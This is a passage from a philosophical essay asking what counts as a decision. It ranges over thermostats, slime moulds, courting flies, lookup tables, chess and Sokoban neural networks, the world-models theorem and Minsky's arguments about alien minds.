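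Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by imagining that its heater has been changed to cool the room. If the thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 18, the thermostat turns on the heater, the room cools to 17, and the thermostat leaves the heater on. An agent would learn to turn the heater off, but the thermostat can't, so it isn't an agent by this test.

The thermostat's designers, however, would have wired it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent, and that simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from that process. This explains why a thermostat seems to have a purpose, but gives no reason to say that it decides. If a plumber had picked the rock because it fitted the pipe, the rock and the plumber together would also pass the test,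 since the plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe, but only the plumber would have made a decision.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, reach the same conclusion about the thermostat using a definition based on Kenton's. They require a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. The thermostat has no model of outcomes, because its designers built their knowledge of heating into it. An advanced robotic gripper, by contrast, models how its force will move an object and can adjust its grip if a finger becomes less responsive.

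Something can pass the causal test without forecasting. The mouse, for example, could learn about the new ice by repeating whatever had recently worked. The outcome-devaluation test detects forecasts better because it gives the rat no chance to learn this way.

A system can also forecast but fail the causal test. If the rules of chess changed so that rooks moved diagonally, a chess program would play as before until somebody updated it. It would still consider moves, forecast their results and choose among them, but with a false model. Perhaps updating the program is just a way of informing it, like telling a human player about the new rule. If so, the program passes, but the result depends heavily on whether a change counts as informing a system or rebuilding it.

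### Agency relative to a frame

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables an investigator includes. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency in general depends on such choices. They start from an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on a choice somebody has to make, not only on the system.

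The simplest ambiguity is where the agent ends and the world begins. When a person feels their way with a stick, we may count the stick as part of either. Kenton and colleagues found that whether something is the source of its own actions depends on which variables the model includes. It is also ambiguous whether a thermostat adapts. Its output changes with the temperature, but its rule for responding to the temperature never changes, and we may count either the output or the rule as its behaviour.

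Goals are the most important case, because any behaviour fits some goal. We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has that as its goal, or even that a rock is trying to convince everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues cite a mathematical result on inferring goals from behaviour. If a system values every outcome at zero, no action is better than any other, so whatever it does is consistent with that goal. Excluding such goals requires a further principle, such as Dennett's suggestion that we attribute goals where doing so is useful.

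Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. The objection is too strong. A train passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform, and anyone can check both facts. Similarly, once we draw the boundary around the thermostat alone, it fails the reversed-heater test no matter who is watching.

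But Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is harder to accept, because the right frame depends on the question we are asking. We should look at the thermostat alone if we want to know whether a new heater will work with it, but include its designers if we want to know why it was wired that way.

Kagan and colleagues prefer to classify systems by how they process information. Class I systems react without memory. Class II systems have memory, but their rules stay fixed. Class III systems change their rules as a result of what they have done, and only they can be agents. The treatment of thermostats in this scheme shows that the problem of frames is hard to avoid. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I but "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, although a bang-bang controller also just switches something on and off. Perhaps the second kind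 has to remember whether it is already on. If so, its class depends on whether we count the position of its switch as a memory.

Class III is also too much to require of a decision, since a chess program with fixed rules would fall short of it however many moves ahead it looked. But Kagan and colleagues are right that behaviour is a poor guide to what happens inside a system. They point out that some modern thermostats use predictive control algorithms, yet deny that even these evaluate alternative possibilities. An engineer could build one that did. A thermostat that calculated how warm the room would be in an hour with the heating on and with it off, and chose on that basis, would be making a decision by the abstract definition.

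### A single cell with two food supplies

Living things are harder to classify than thermostats because nobody designed them or has a complete description of how they work. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell, sometimes very large, with many nuclei and no neurons. In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) tested it on the two-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find out which of two slot machines pays better without wasting too much money on the worse one.

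The researchers put a piece of slime mould between two strips, each 31 millimetres long and made up of one-millimetre blocks of agar jelly. In one version, four evenly spaced blocks on one strip and eight on the other contained oats. A camera took a picture every ten minutes for up to two days. The researchers counted a strip as "chosen" if the slime mould reached the end of it first.

In the vast majority of trials, the cell chose the richer strip. On average it explored about seven blocks on both strips, then advanced rapidly along the better one. When the researchers put the oats in random positions, it explored about eleven blocks before advancing along one strip. In many of these trials the poorer strip had more food near the start, so the cell wasn't just following the first food it found. When the two strips were equally good, it went on exploring both, which shows that it didn't abandon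 a strip in other trials for lack of material to cover both.

Reid and colleagues then compared ten rules that the cell might be following. The one that fitted best was:

P(right) = A_R / (A_L + A_R)

where A_R is the number of food blocks the cell has found on the right, plus one, and A_L is the same for the left. A cell that has found five on the right and two on the left would next move right with probability 6/9, or about 67 per cent. A rule based on sensing nearby food fitted much worse. So did the Gittins index, a calculation that takes future rewards into account and gives the best possible results in problems of this kind.

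The best-fitting rule depends only on food that the cell has already found, and the cell may not need to count to follow it. The cell consists of many small units that pulse rhythmically. When a unit senses food, it pulses faster, which makes its neighbours speed up and draws the cell's fluid towards the food. Reid and colleagues suggest that good areas could reinforce themselves this way, without any central comparison.

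Still, something in the cell must keep a rough record of how much food it has found on each side, because its next move depends on both. We could call these records estimates of what each side will yield or traces of past meals, and the experiment can't settle which is right. If they are estimates, the cell would be close to Salamon's CSA, except that it moves in proportion to the estimates instead of always choosing the option with the highest one. A version of the devaluation test might help, if researchers could make the cell averse to oats somewhere else and then see whether it avoided the richer strip before touching oats there again.

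The other criteria also give mixed results. The cell responds when the yields change, but one fixed rule produces all of its responses, so whether its policy has changed depends on the frame. Reid and colleagues cite evidence that slime moulds make some of the same economically irrational choices as humans, starlings and honeybees. No single set of utilities would fit such choices. *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms*, a review that covers slime moulds and pea plants, uses the cautious term "decision-like behaviours", which seems about right for *Physarum*.

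### The courting fly

Researchers have traced much of the brain circuit behind one case of what looks like fruit flies weighing risk against reward. In *Mating proximity blinds threat perception*, Cazalé-Debat, Scheunemann and colleagues (2024) put male flies with immobile females and, once courtship had begun, moved a paddle back and forth through a beam of light for 30 seconds to cast a shadow like a predator's. The shadow began after seven seconds of courtship for 47 males, after two minutes for 50 and after four minutes for 52. Early in courtship, the males stopped courting at once and ran or froze. The further courtship had progressed, the less effect the shadow had.

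This seems sensible, since a male that is about to mate has more to lose by running away. The mechanism is fairly simple. Visual neurons called LC16 respond to the shadow and trigger the release of serotonin, which inhibits the neurons that drive courtship. As the male repeatedly bends his abdomen in attempts to mate, activity builds up in certain dopamine neurons, and the dopamine suppresses LC16. When the researchers fixed a male's abdomen so that he couldn't bend it, dopamine activity didn't build up, and LC16 went on responding to the shadow late in courtship.

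The neurobiologist Björn Brembs (2024), in *What is a decision?*, doubts that this is a decision. He thinks a decision requires at least two real options, and if dopamine stops the shadow from registering as a threat, the male has only one thing to respond to. If people chose between red and white wine like this, Brembs suggests, they would be choosing between a full glass and an empty one. He gives a similar example from leeches, which normally swim away from a strong touch but ignore it while feeding, because serotonin blocks signals from their touch neurons. He worries that more and more behaviours look like decisions only until someone discovers how neurons produce them.

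However, the fly's option of fleeing may not be entirely gone. When Cazalé-Debat and colleagues artificially activated the dopamine neurons, courting males ignored the shadow but solitary males still fled. The researchers infer that dopamine weakens the threat signal without silencing it, and that the drive to court overrides the weakened signal. If so, two responses still compete, even late in courtship.

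But two reflexes can compete without either involving a forecast. The best candidate for a forecast in the fly is the dopamine signal, which rises as mating gets closer. The researchers also produced this rise in males with no female present, by artificially making them bend their abdomens, so the signal seems to track the movement more than the prospect of mating. This isn't conclusive, because the signal could be a mistaken forecast, but no part of the circuit that the researchers describe seems to represent what would happen if the male fled or stayed. The weighing of fleeing against staying may have happened through natural selection, which favoured males whose circuits worked this way.

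Brembs proposes studying choices that have no outward reason, such as which way a tethered fly turns when it can see only the inside of a ping-pong ball. Philosophers call this "picking", as opposed to "choosing" for a reason. Brembs thinks picking is closer to what people mean by a decision, because the outcome comes from within the animal. Picking fits the abstract definition less well, because a fly that turns left or right at random has two options but need not have forecast where either would lead.

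The table compares these cases, leaving out the designers of the thermostat and the chess program.

| | Represents alternatives | Intentional stance helps | Choices fit expected utility | Adapts if its actions have different effects | Decides, on the abstract definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman at the fork | yes | yes | yes, in this case | yes | yes |
| Chess program | yes | yes | roughly | only if updated | yes |
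| Planet | no | no | only trivially | no | no |
| Rock in a pipe | no | no | only trivially | no | no |
| Ordinary thermostat | no | barely | only trivially | no | no |
| Slime mould | unclear | somewhat | not always | depends on the frame | doubtful |
| Courting fly | unclear | yes | not tested | not tested | probably not |

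## Acting well without forecasting

Slime moulds and flies face simple situations, so it would not be very surprising if they managed without predicting anything. A harder case would be something that did nearly everything a person does well, without comparing outcomes when it acted. If such a thing never decides, then acting well is poor evidence of deciding.

### The machine that talks from a list

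A lookup table stores a ready-made action for every possible input. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes one that can hold a conversation. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines programmers listing every one in which the second speaker talks sense, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a visitor types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. After the visitor replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth.

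This machine would pass an hour-long Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block's machine doesn't make decisions by the abstract definition, although another machine without intelligence might. It goes through many candidate replies but selects them only by matching the lines already typed. Each stored conversation runs on to the end, so the list contains a good deal about what might come next. Block's machine doesn't use those continuations, though another program could use them to find the reply most likely to cheer the visitor up.

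Excluding the machine need not be chauvinist. Block points out that one can say a particular kind of process never produces intelligent behaviour without saying that only our kind does. The same applies to deciding, so this example gives us no reason to exclude the alien at the fork.

No behavioural test would show that a system was a lookup table if the table were big enough. Block extends his argument from conversation to behaviour in general, on the grounds that a being's senses could register only finitely many different stimuli in a given time. A table with a separate entry for every combination of history and current goal would stop pursuing a reward that had lost its value, and it would learn to turn off a heater that had started cooling the room. Tests of these behaviours are therefore good evidence only about things that we have other reasons to think are not tables.

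### How fast the table grows

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, calculates how big Block's table would have to be. If the visitor can type 500 characters per turn, using 95 different characters, there are 95⁵⁰⁰ possible first messages, or about 7.3 × 10⁹⁸⁸. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so McDermott allows only messages built from 10,000 common words, plus a few invented words and punctuation marks, which leaves about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷. The volume of the observable universe is only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than an atom.

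That is for one turn. With fifty exchanges in the hour, the table needs roughly

(10³⁶⁷)⁵⁰ = 10¹⁸³⁵⁰

entries. (McDermott prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, apparently a slip, but either number is absurd.)

The table grows so fast because it can keep track of what the visitor said only through separate branches. Suppose the visitor gives the name Pradeep and later asks the machine to repeat it. An ordinary program would save the name and print it when needed. The table needs one branch for Pradeep, another for Michio, and so on for every name anyone might type. McDermott argues that the table's defenders can't add shortcuts like saving the name and still call the program trivial, because finding enough of them to hold a conversation would amount to solving the hard problems of artificial intelligence.

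Even for the fork in the road, a table would be too large if it had to cover enough detail. Distinguishing five levels of traffic on each of twenty stretches of road would require 5²⁰ entries, about 95 trillion, for just one driver with one goal.

So nobody will ever encounter Block's machine, and no brain works that way. Anything that acts well in a very wide range of situations must calculate its actions somehow. Adlam and colleagues use this to argue that such a system must predict what its actions would do. They add that a table can only interpolate in situations it has no entry for, which works badly if features of the environment interact in unexpected ways. For example, a table that covers rain and roadworks separately may produce a bad action when they occur together. But a system might calculate a good action directly from the features of a situation, without forecasting its results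 or representing what any other action would lead to.

### Was the deciding done earlier?

Block says that all the intelligence his machine shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it for that very conversation. He compares the machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that aren't its own. The difference is that a person speaking over a radio hears the question before answering, whereas Block's programmers worked out every reply before the conversation began.

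Perhaps whenever something acts well without comparing outcomes, somebody or something compared them earlier. People sometimes do this for themselves. The woman at the fork could plan over lunch to take the coast road if the sign before the junction warns of a queue. If she then sees the warning and turns without another thought, she made her decision at lunch. An engineer who gives a car a fixed rule for the fork has also decided something, but the car hasn't.

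McDermott objects that a conversation table need not come from people thinking up replies. Suppose scientists had a working computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind. Automatic rules for rewriting programs could turn that model into a table that gave the same replies. McDermott argues that we should credit the table with any mental states we credit to the model, because the table is an optimised version of the same program. He thinks people miss this because they focus on the simple lookup procedure and ignore the table as a whole.

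That may be plausible for beliefs. If the model believed that it rained yesterday, and all the table's replies fit that belief, perhaps the table believes it too. It is much less plausible for deciding, which happens at a particular time. Software tools already simplify programs before they run. A tool may replace the sum 347 + 702 with 1,049, for example, and the finished program will never add those two numbers. Likewise, turning Aunt Bertha's model into a table would keep the results of her comparisons but remove the comparisons.

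What a table stores also matters, because only a table of *actions* leaves a program nothing to decide. Computers have built tables for chess endings with up to seven pieces by working backwards from the final positions. These tables typically record how a position will end with best play, not which move to make. A program that uses one still has to look up the position after each legal move and compare the results, so it makes a decision under the abstract definition. A navigation program that remembered the travel time for each road would also have to compare those times.

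Training is less plausible than a designer as the earlier decider. In training by trial and error, an algorithm makes the actions that preceded good results more likely. Some methods forecast how well things will go, but a simple one need not. A program could learn to take the better road because thousands of its earlier drives had gone badly, without anything having predicted a bad drive. Natural selection is similar. If it shaped the courting fly's response to shadows, it did so because some males died and others left offspring, without anything having predicted their deaths. Saying that evolution weighed the risk for the fly is a figure of speech.

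So some good actions go back to an earlier decision, but others don't go back to any. New situations are an even bigger problem for the idea that every good action does. A designer may have chosen a general rule, but can't have compared the options in a situation they never imagined. If a system still handles that situation well, we have to ask what the system itself is doing.

### Chess without search

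Chess is a good test of whether an agent can act well without forecasting, because players constantly reach positions that nobody has seen before. Conventional chess programs try out moves on an internal board, then possible replies, then replies to those. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to play without this procedure. They had the chess program Stockfish 16 score the moves available in each position from 10 million games, which gave about 15 billion training examples. Their largest network had 270 million adjustable numbers. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

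The program still forecasts, although the title suggests superb play without forecasting. It uses the network to estimate how likely each legal move is to lead to a win, then plays the move with the highest estimate. This is almost exactly Salamon's CSA. Each estimate is a forecast of where a move leads, even though the program skips the steps in between, much as a driver may know that the coast road takes forty minutes without picturing the bends.

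Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to output the move Stockfish would choose, without estimating the value of any move. This version is the better test because, from the outside, it looks like a rule that assigns a move to each position. Stockfish compared moves when it produced the training data, but mostly in other positions, so those comparisons can't be the decision behind a good move in a new position. The network either compares moves itself or finds good ones without comparing them, and nobody can tell which from the moves alone.

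### Looking inside the network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for an answer inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Leela usually combines a neural network with search, but they studied the network alone, which proposes a move after processing the board once. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can check what it stores about each one.

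In one experiment, the researchers replaced the network's internal numbers for a single square with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much this changed the network's choice. Some of the squares that mattered most were ones where the player would move on a later turn. The researchers also found parts of the network that carried information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones. They then trained a small program called a probe to read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 per cent of the time in positions where Leela found a single best line of play.

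A probe shows only that the network contains information about later moves. The replacement experiment is more important because it shows that the network uses this information to choose its present move. But a network could represent one good line of play without comparing it with others, so these experiments are better evidence of forecasting than of comparing.

Bush, Chung and colleagues come closer to finding a comparison in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. "Model-free" means the designers gave the network no model of the game to plan with, and it learned by trial and error.

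The researchers trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these directions formed a route across the board. Changing the network's internal numbers to represent another route could make it follow that route instead. The network also solved more puzzles when it had extra processing time before moving, and this ability appeared in training at about the same time as the plans. It built its plans in a way that resembled searching forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once.

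If that description is right, the network extends possible routes and abandons the ones that fail, which is close to what the abstract definition requires. Trial and error would then have produced a system that forecasts, even if the training process didn't forecast anything. But chess and Sokoban have fixed rules and strongly reward planning, so we can't infer from two successes there what other networks do.

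### What a general agent's policy reveals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve enough different goals must, in one sense, have a model of the world, regardless of how it works inside. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent can respond to what it senses without building an internal one.

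Their agents act in an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. P is the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state, for example that taking the motorway leads to a jam. P doesn't change over time. A world model here is a set of estimates of P for every state, action and next state. The agent is simply a policy, though its actions can depend on everything that has happened so far.

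Two numbers measure the agent's ability. The goal depth n is the largest number of subgoals, one after another, that a goal can contain. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve some goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time. If the agent stays within δ for every goal up to depth n, and n is more than 1, one can calculate an estimate of P from its policy alone, with an error of at most

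√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose the motorway jams on half of all evenings, so that P = 0.5, and the agent can handle goals of depth 101. Then:

δ = 0: √(0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.07  
δ = 0.5: √(0.5 / 50) = 0.10

Even an agent that performs badly reveals a lot if it can pursue long enough goals. With δ = 0.9 and n = 1,001, the maximum error is again about 0.07.

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, a driverless car could be given the goal to *either* flash its lights, then take the motorway on fifty evenings and meet a jam on at most k of them, *or* sound its horn, then take the motorway on fifty evenings and meet a jam on more than k. Each half has a depth of 101, with one subgoal for the signal and two for each evening. The car can't control the traffic, so all it can do is pick the more likely half, and its first action reveals which half it picked.

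If the motorway jams half the time, the chance of at most 24 jams in fifty evenings is about 44 per cent, and the chance of at most 25 is about 56 per cent. As k rises one step at a time, a perfect car therefore sounds its horn for every k up to 24 and flashes its lights from 25 onwards. Dividing 25 by 50 gives 0.5, the right probability. A car with δ = 0.5 may pick the less likely outcome if it is at least half as likely as the other. It could first flash its lights anywhere from k = 23 to k = 27, which gives estimates between 0.46 and 0.54. Repeating the procedure for every action in every state recovers the whole model.

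Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of this method on agents in a small random world with 20 states and five actions. With the maximum query depth set to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents' training increased from 500 to 10,000 steps. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem. But the researchers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it. The experiment shows that one can recover such a model from an agent's behavior, but it doesn't show that agents built in other ways also plan.

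### Immediate goals, chance and fog

The theorem does not hold for agents with only immediate goals, which they must achieve with their next step. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything useful about P. Suppose both roads are equally likely to jam tonight, and the goal is to avoid a jam on the next stretch. Either road is then a perfect choice, whether the chance of a jam is 1 per cent or 99 per cent. An agent with immediate goals needs to know at most which action is best, not how likely each result is.

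Such agents may still forecast. The woman at the fork used a probability of 0.25 for a jam, but we couldn't infer that number from her choice of road. An agent can make decisions without being general enough for the theorem to apply.

The original theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that act partly at random, the proof requires δ below 0.5, because an agent with δ = 0.5 could choose between the two halves of every goal by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. The guarantee is also weaker. If a motorway jams half the time and the goals have depth 101, the maximum error for an agent with δ = 0 is about 0.11 instead of 0.07.

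The result for partly hidden environments is stranger. In fog so thick that every place looks the same, the driverless car can still pick the likelier half of an either-or goal, give the right signal and then drive at random, because it will eventually take the motorway often enough. It might achieve the goal without knowing it. Cifuentes explains that these goals require reasoning only at the first step, and that the result might not hold if the car were penalised for being slow. The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of where the car really is. If they were stated only in terms of what the car could observe, and everything looked the same, a perfect car would need no model.

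### Containing a model without using it

The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent, so a lookup table could satisfy it, and the table can sometimes be small. The car needs just 51 stored entries to answer the either-or questions about the motorway, one for each value of k from 0 to 50. The first 25 are "sound the horn" and the other 26 are "flash the lights". Anyone who knows what the entries are for can work out from them that the motorway jams half the time. But the list doesn't contain the number 0.5, and the car makes no prediction when it reads its first action from the list.

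Similarly, a scientist can use tree rings to estimate rainfall in past centuries, but the tree doesn't use them to time its growth. When Richens and colleagues say that an agent "contains" a world model, they mean that its policy determines one. They say that they haven't shown the agent uses the model to plan, and that they make no deeper claims about what it knows.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes several ways in which knowledge of the world can guide action. An agent may plan with a model when it has to act. A model may instead supply simulated experience during training to improve a policy. Or a learned policy may act directly, with some knowledge of the world implicit in it. All three could produce a policy that satisfies the theorem, but only the first clearly involves forecasting at the time of action. In the second, a simulator could have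 made all the forecasts months before the agent acted.

Adlam and colleagues cite the theorem in support of their account of agency, but they claim more than it shows. They say that a system that selects the best action across a wide range of circumstances must, in effect, contain a world model and also model its environment continuously as it acts. The theorem supports only the first of these claims. For the second, they rely on their argument about the size of tables, which doesn't rule out a system that calculates its actions without forecasting.

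The theorem also sets the wrong standard for judging whether an agent decides. It compares the agent with the best possible performance in the real world, so an agent with a badly mistaken model may fail the test even if it compares its options carefully. Richens and colleagues offer another version, in which the agent need only do nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The same method then recovers that model, even if it is false. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, which was the point in dispute.

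Experiments like those on Leela and the Sokoban network are therefore better evidence of deciding than the theorem is. Researchers changed what a network represented about the future and checked whether its present action changed too, which can't be done with the 51-entry list because it contains no forecast.

The answer may also vary from one action to the next. Adlam and colleagues allow that the difference between fitting a situation to past cases and modelling it is one of degree. A chess network might recognise a common opening and produce the usual reply, but look ahead in an unfamiliar ending. If so, it would decide on only some of its moves. Similarly, the neighbour might drive home from habit most evenings but compare the two roads when he has a train to catch.

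## Whether intelligent aliens would decide as we do

The abstract definition counts the imaginary alien at the fork as deciding, but that doesn't make it likely that any such alien exists. Whether an alien's mental processes would resemble human deliberation depends on physics and evolution, but whether they would count as decisions depends on what "decision" means. Even if every intelligent species in the galaxy weighed its reasons in words, deciding might not require words, just as flying doesn't require feathers, even on an island where only birds fly. And if no alien deliberated, a defender of the deliberation requirement could consistently conclude that no alien decides.

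We have no intelligent aliens to study, so the evidence about whether they would decide as we do is indirect. It comes from arguments about what any problem-solver needs, and from cases on Earth where evolution seems to have solved the same problem more than once.

### Minsky's argument

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the artificial intelligence pioneer Minsky (1985) argued that humans and aliens could converse if the aliens wanted to, because both would think in similar ways. By intelligence, he meant the ability to solve hard problems quickly, such as how to build a spaceship. Evolution took a trillion bird-years to produce flight, whereas people needed only hundreds of person-years to work out how to fly, so having wings does not show that birds are intelligent.

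Minsky's first argument, which he calls "economics", starts from the fact that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. No two problems are the same in every respect, so experience is useful only to a mind that can pick out what different problems have in common. A scene with 50 features has 2⁵⁰ subsets of features, about a quadrillion, and a mind that treated them all alike would never see the same thing twice. Grouping features into objects solves this. The mind must also learn which of its actions change which features, so it needs a notion of cause. It needs goals to manage its time. The most powerful discoveries, he thinks, are those that let an animal predict the results of a chain of actions before taking any of them.

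He expects intelligent aliens to have seven things:

- subgoals, which divide a hard problem into easier ones
- sub-objects, for describing things by their parts and relations
- symbols for causes, to explain how things change
- memories of similar problems
- economics, meaning ways to allocate scarce resources
- planning, which organises the work before the details are settled
- self-awareness, so that the problem-solver looks after its own welfare

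But perhaps aliens could manage all this in ways we haven't thought of. Minsky's second argument, "sparseness", is meant to show that there are few alternatives. He claims that when fairly simple processes produce two similar things, the two will tend to be identical.

Minsky's evidence is a survey of Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols by following a finite set of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow worked through the first few thousand, starting with the smallest sets of rules. Some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps for ever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Machines that count in some other way would have to be far more complicated, so a mind that searched through simple processes would find ordinary counting first.

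Arithmetic is also very hard to alter. If 139 and 145 were the same number, then 6 would have to equal 0, and 4 + 5 would have to equal 3. A sum could then be smaller than either of the numbers added, which would make the system useless for keeping track of sheep. Minsky concludes that anything resembling arithmetic either is arithmetic or is hopelessly complicated, and that this is why we could discuss numbers with aliens.

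### From counting to planning

None of Minsky's machines planned anything. He calls his arguments "very weak" and says he only suspects that ideas about objects, causes and goals are as isolated as arithmetic.

It seems doubtful that intelligent aliens would all plan in the same way. A small change to arithmetic ruins it, but a small change to a planning method usually gives another that works slightly better or worse. A planner can search forwards from its present situation or backwards from its goal. It can look one step ahead or twenty, and it can stop at the first acceptable plan or keep looking for the best. If many such methods work, aliens could all plan but in quite different ways. These differences would matter little under the abstract definition, which covers all of them, but a good deal if a decision had to closely resemble human deliberation.

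Economics supports the step to planning better than sparseness does. Limited materials rule out a lookup table for a complicated world, but they can also favour doing without forecasts, as the courting fly seems to. Forecasting is most useful for new problems. A species could in theory reach space by launching rockets at random and copying those that worked, but predicting which designs will work would take far less time and material. Minsky's argument therefore depends largely on his focus on aliens that solve new problems quickly.

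The Sokoban network learned by trial and error to plan, which is roughly what one would expect if searches through possible minds tend to find planning. However, it learned on a puzzle that strongly rewards planning.

Minsky also has an objection to the alien at the fork, which considers everything it knows about both roads at once. He thinks people who admire "holistic" minds overlook their drawbacks. A mind that divides a scene into parts can use the same machinery on each part in turn. A mind that stored whole scenes, like holograms, could easily tell whether one picture contained another, but would struggle to tell whether a picture contained two things in a particular relation. It would also learn very little, because two scenes would match only if they were almost identical, so it couldn't use last Tuesday's jam to predict tonight's traffic.

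This is a good objection to a mind that doesn't represent separate things at all. But the alien might distinguish roads, cars and bridges and still evaluate both roads at the same time. It would need more machinery than a mind that evaluated them one after the other, but that doesn't make it impossible.

If Minsky is right, aliens would probably resemble us in representing goals and predicting the effects of actions. He also expects their thoughts to be structured like language, in that one whole description can be part of another. He gives no reason to think that they would silently talk to themselves or feel that their options were open.

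### Once or many times

The animals that consider options may all have inherited the trait from a common ancestor, as one of Salamon's readers pointed out, or it may have evolved separately on several branches. If it evolved only once on Earth, it might be a fluke, but if it evolved repeatedly, it is more likely to have evolved in aliens too.

Crows and apes are the best evidence that flexible planning evolved more than once. *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and the perception of time, reports that the lineages of corvids (the crow family) and mammals separated about 320 million years ago, yet corvids and great apes both plan flexibly for the future. According to a review of his book *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux thinks mammals and at least some birds can use mental models to imagine solutions before trying them,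 while fish, reptiles and amphibians apparently can't. Birds descend from reptiles, so if he is right, the ability probably evolved at least twice.

That is a small number, and the evidence for it is partly negative. Researchers may not yet have found the right test for a lizard. Birds and mammals also started with similar brains, inherited from their common ancestor, so the two cases are not fully independent.

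Cuttlefish are much more distant relatives, whose lineage separated from ours over 550 million years ago. Their brains have no hippocampus, which mammals depend on for memory. According to *Time in mind*, cuttlefish can still remember the circumstances in which they learned what a cue meant. Memory is on Minsky's list, but remembering where one learned something is not the same as comparing possible actions.

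Even if planning has evolved more than once, it may have needed particular surroundings. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* links planning to the move onto land about 380 million years ago, when vertebrates began to see roughly 100 times further. An animal in water often has about a second to react to what it sees, which leaves little time to compare escape routes. On land it has far longer, and trees and hills give it more routes to compare. Aliens that evolved in murky water might therefore have had less use for planning, at least for escaping predators.

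### When considering options doesn't pay

Salamon was interested in agents that consider options, but she doubted that they are always the best design. If you were building an agent called Joe to earn money for you and knew nothing about his world, the best Joe might be a jumble of wires that happens to have useful physical effects. But if the world responded only to Joe's policy, and not to whatever else goes on inside him, you could fill him with any machinery you liked without reducing his earnings, including the calculation you would have used to choose his actions yourself.

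Even so, this Joe does no better than one with a perfect lookup table. He has an advantage only because nobody could write the table. In chess, for example, he can wait for his opponent's move and then think only about the resulting position.

The condition that only policy matters is never exactly true. Thinking uses energy and gives off heat, and Minsky notes that brains require nourishment and make animals clumsier. These effects are often small enough to ignore. When the woman at the fork compares the two roads, the heat from her brain doesn't affect the traffic. Salamon suggests that for a very advanced technology that computes close to the limits of physical efficiency, the heat of a computation might matter as much as the action it led to, and something that didn't consider options might do better.

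The physics behind this worry is sound. *Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies* (2025) concludes that any device that carries out a complex strategy, responding to events as they happen, must give off some heat. Suppose a civilisation with very little energy to spare would gain 3 units of energy by taking the better of two actions, but would use 5 units finding out which one that was. It would do better to follow a fixed rule.

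Still, somebody would have to compare the rule with the alternatives to know that it required less computation, and a planner can include the resources that thinking uses among the outcomes it forecasts. If computation takes a lot of resources, that is therefore a reason to expect advanced aliens to consider their options less often, but not to expect that they never would.

Minsky concedes that his arguments about these aliens may apply only to relatively early stages of mental evolution, when beings are still concerned with survival, communication and control over the physical world. Later, they might have concerns that we couldn't understand, though they might still keep account of the space and time they used. He and Salamon therefore disagree less than it seems, because his argument is about how a species becomes intelligent and her doubt is about what it might build afterwards. But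 humans have had radio for little more than a century, so any species that contacts us has probably had it for longer and may be well past the stage that Minsky's argument covers.

### A choice that no single bee makes

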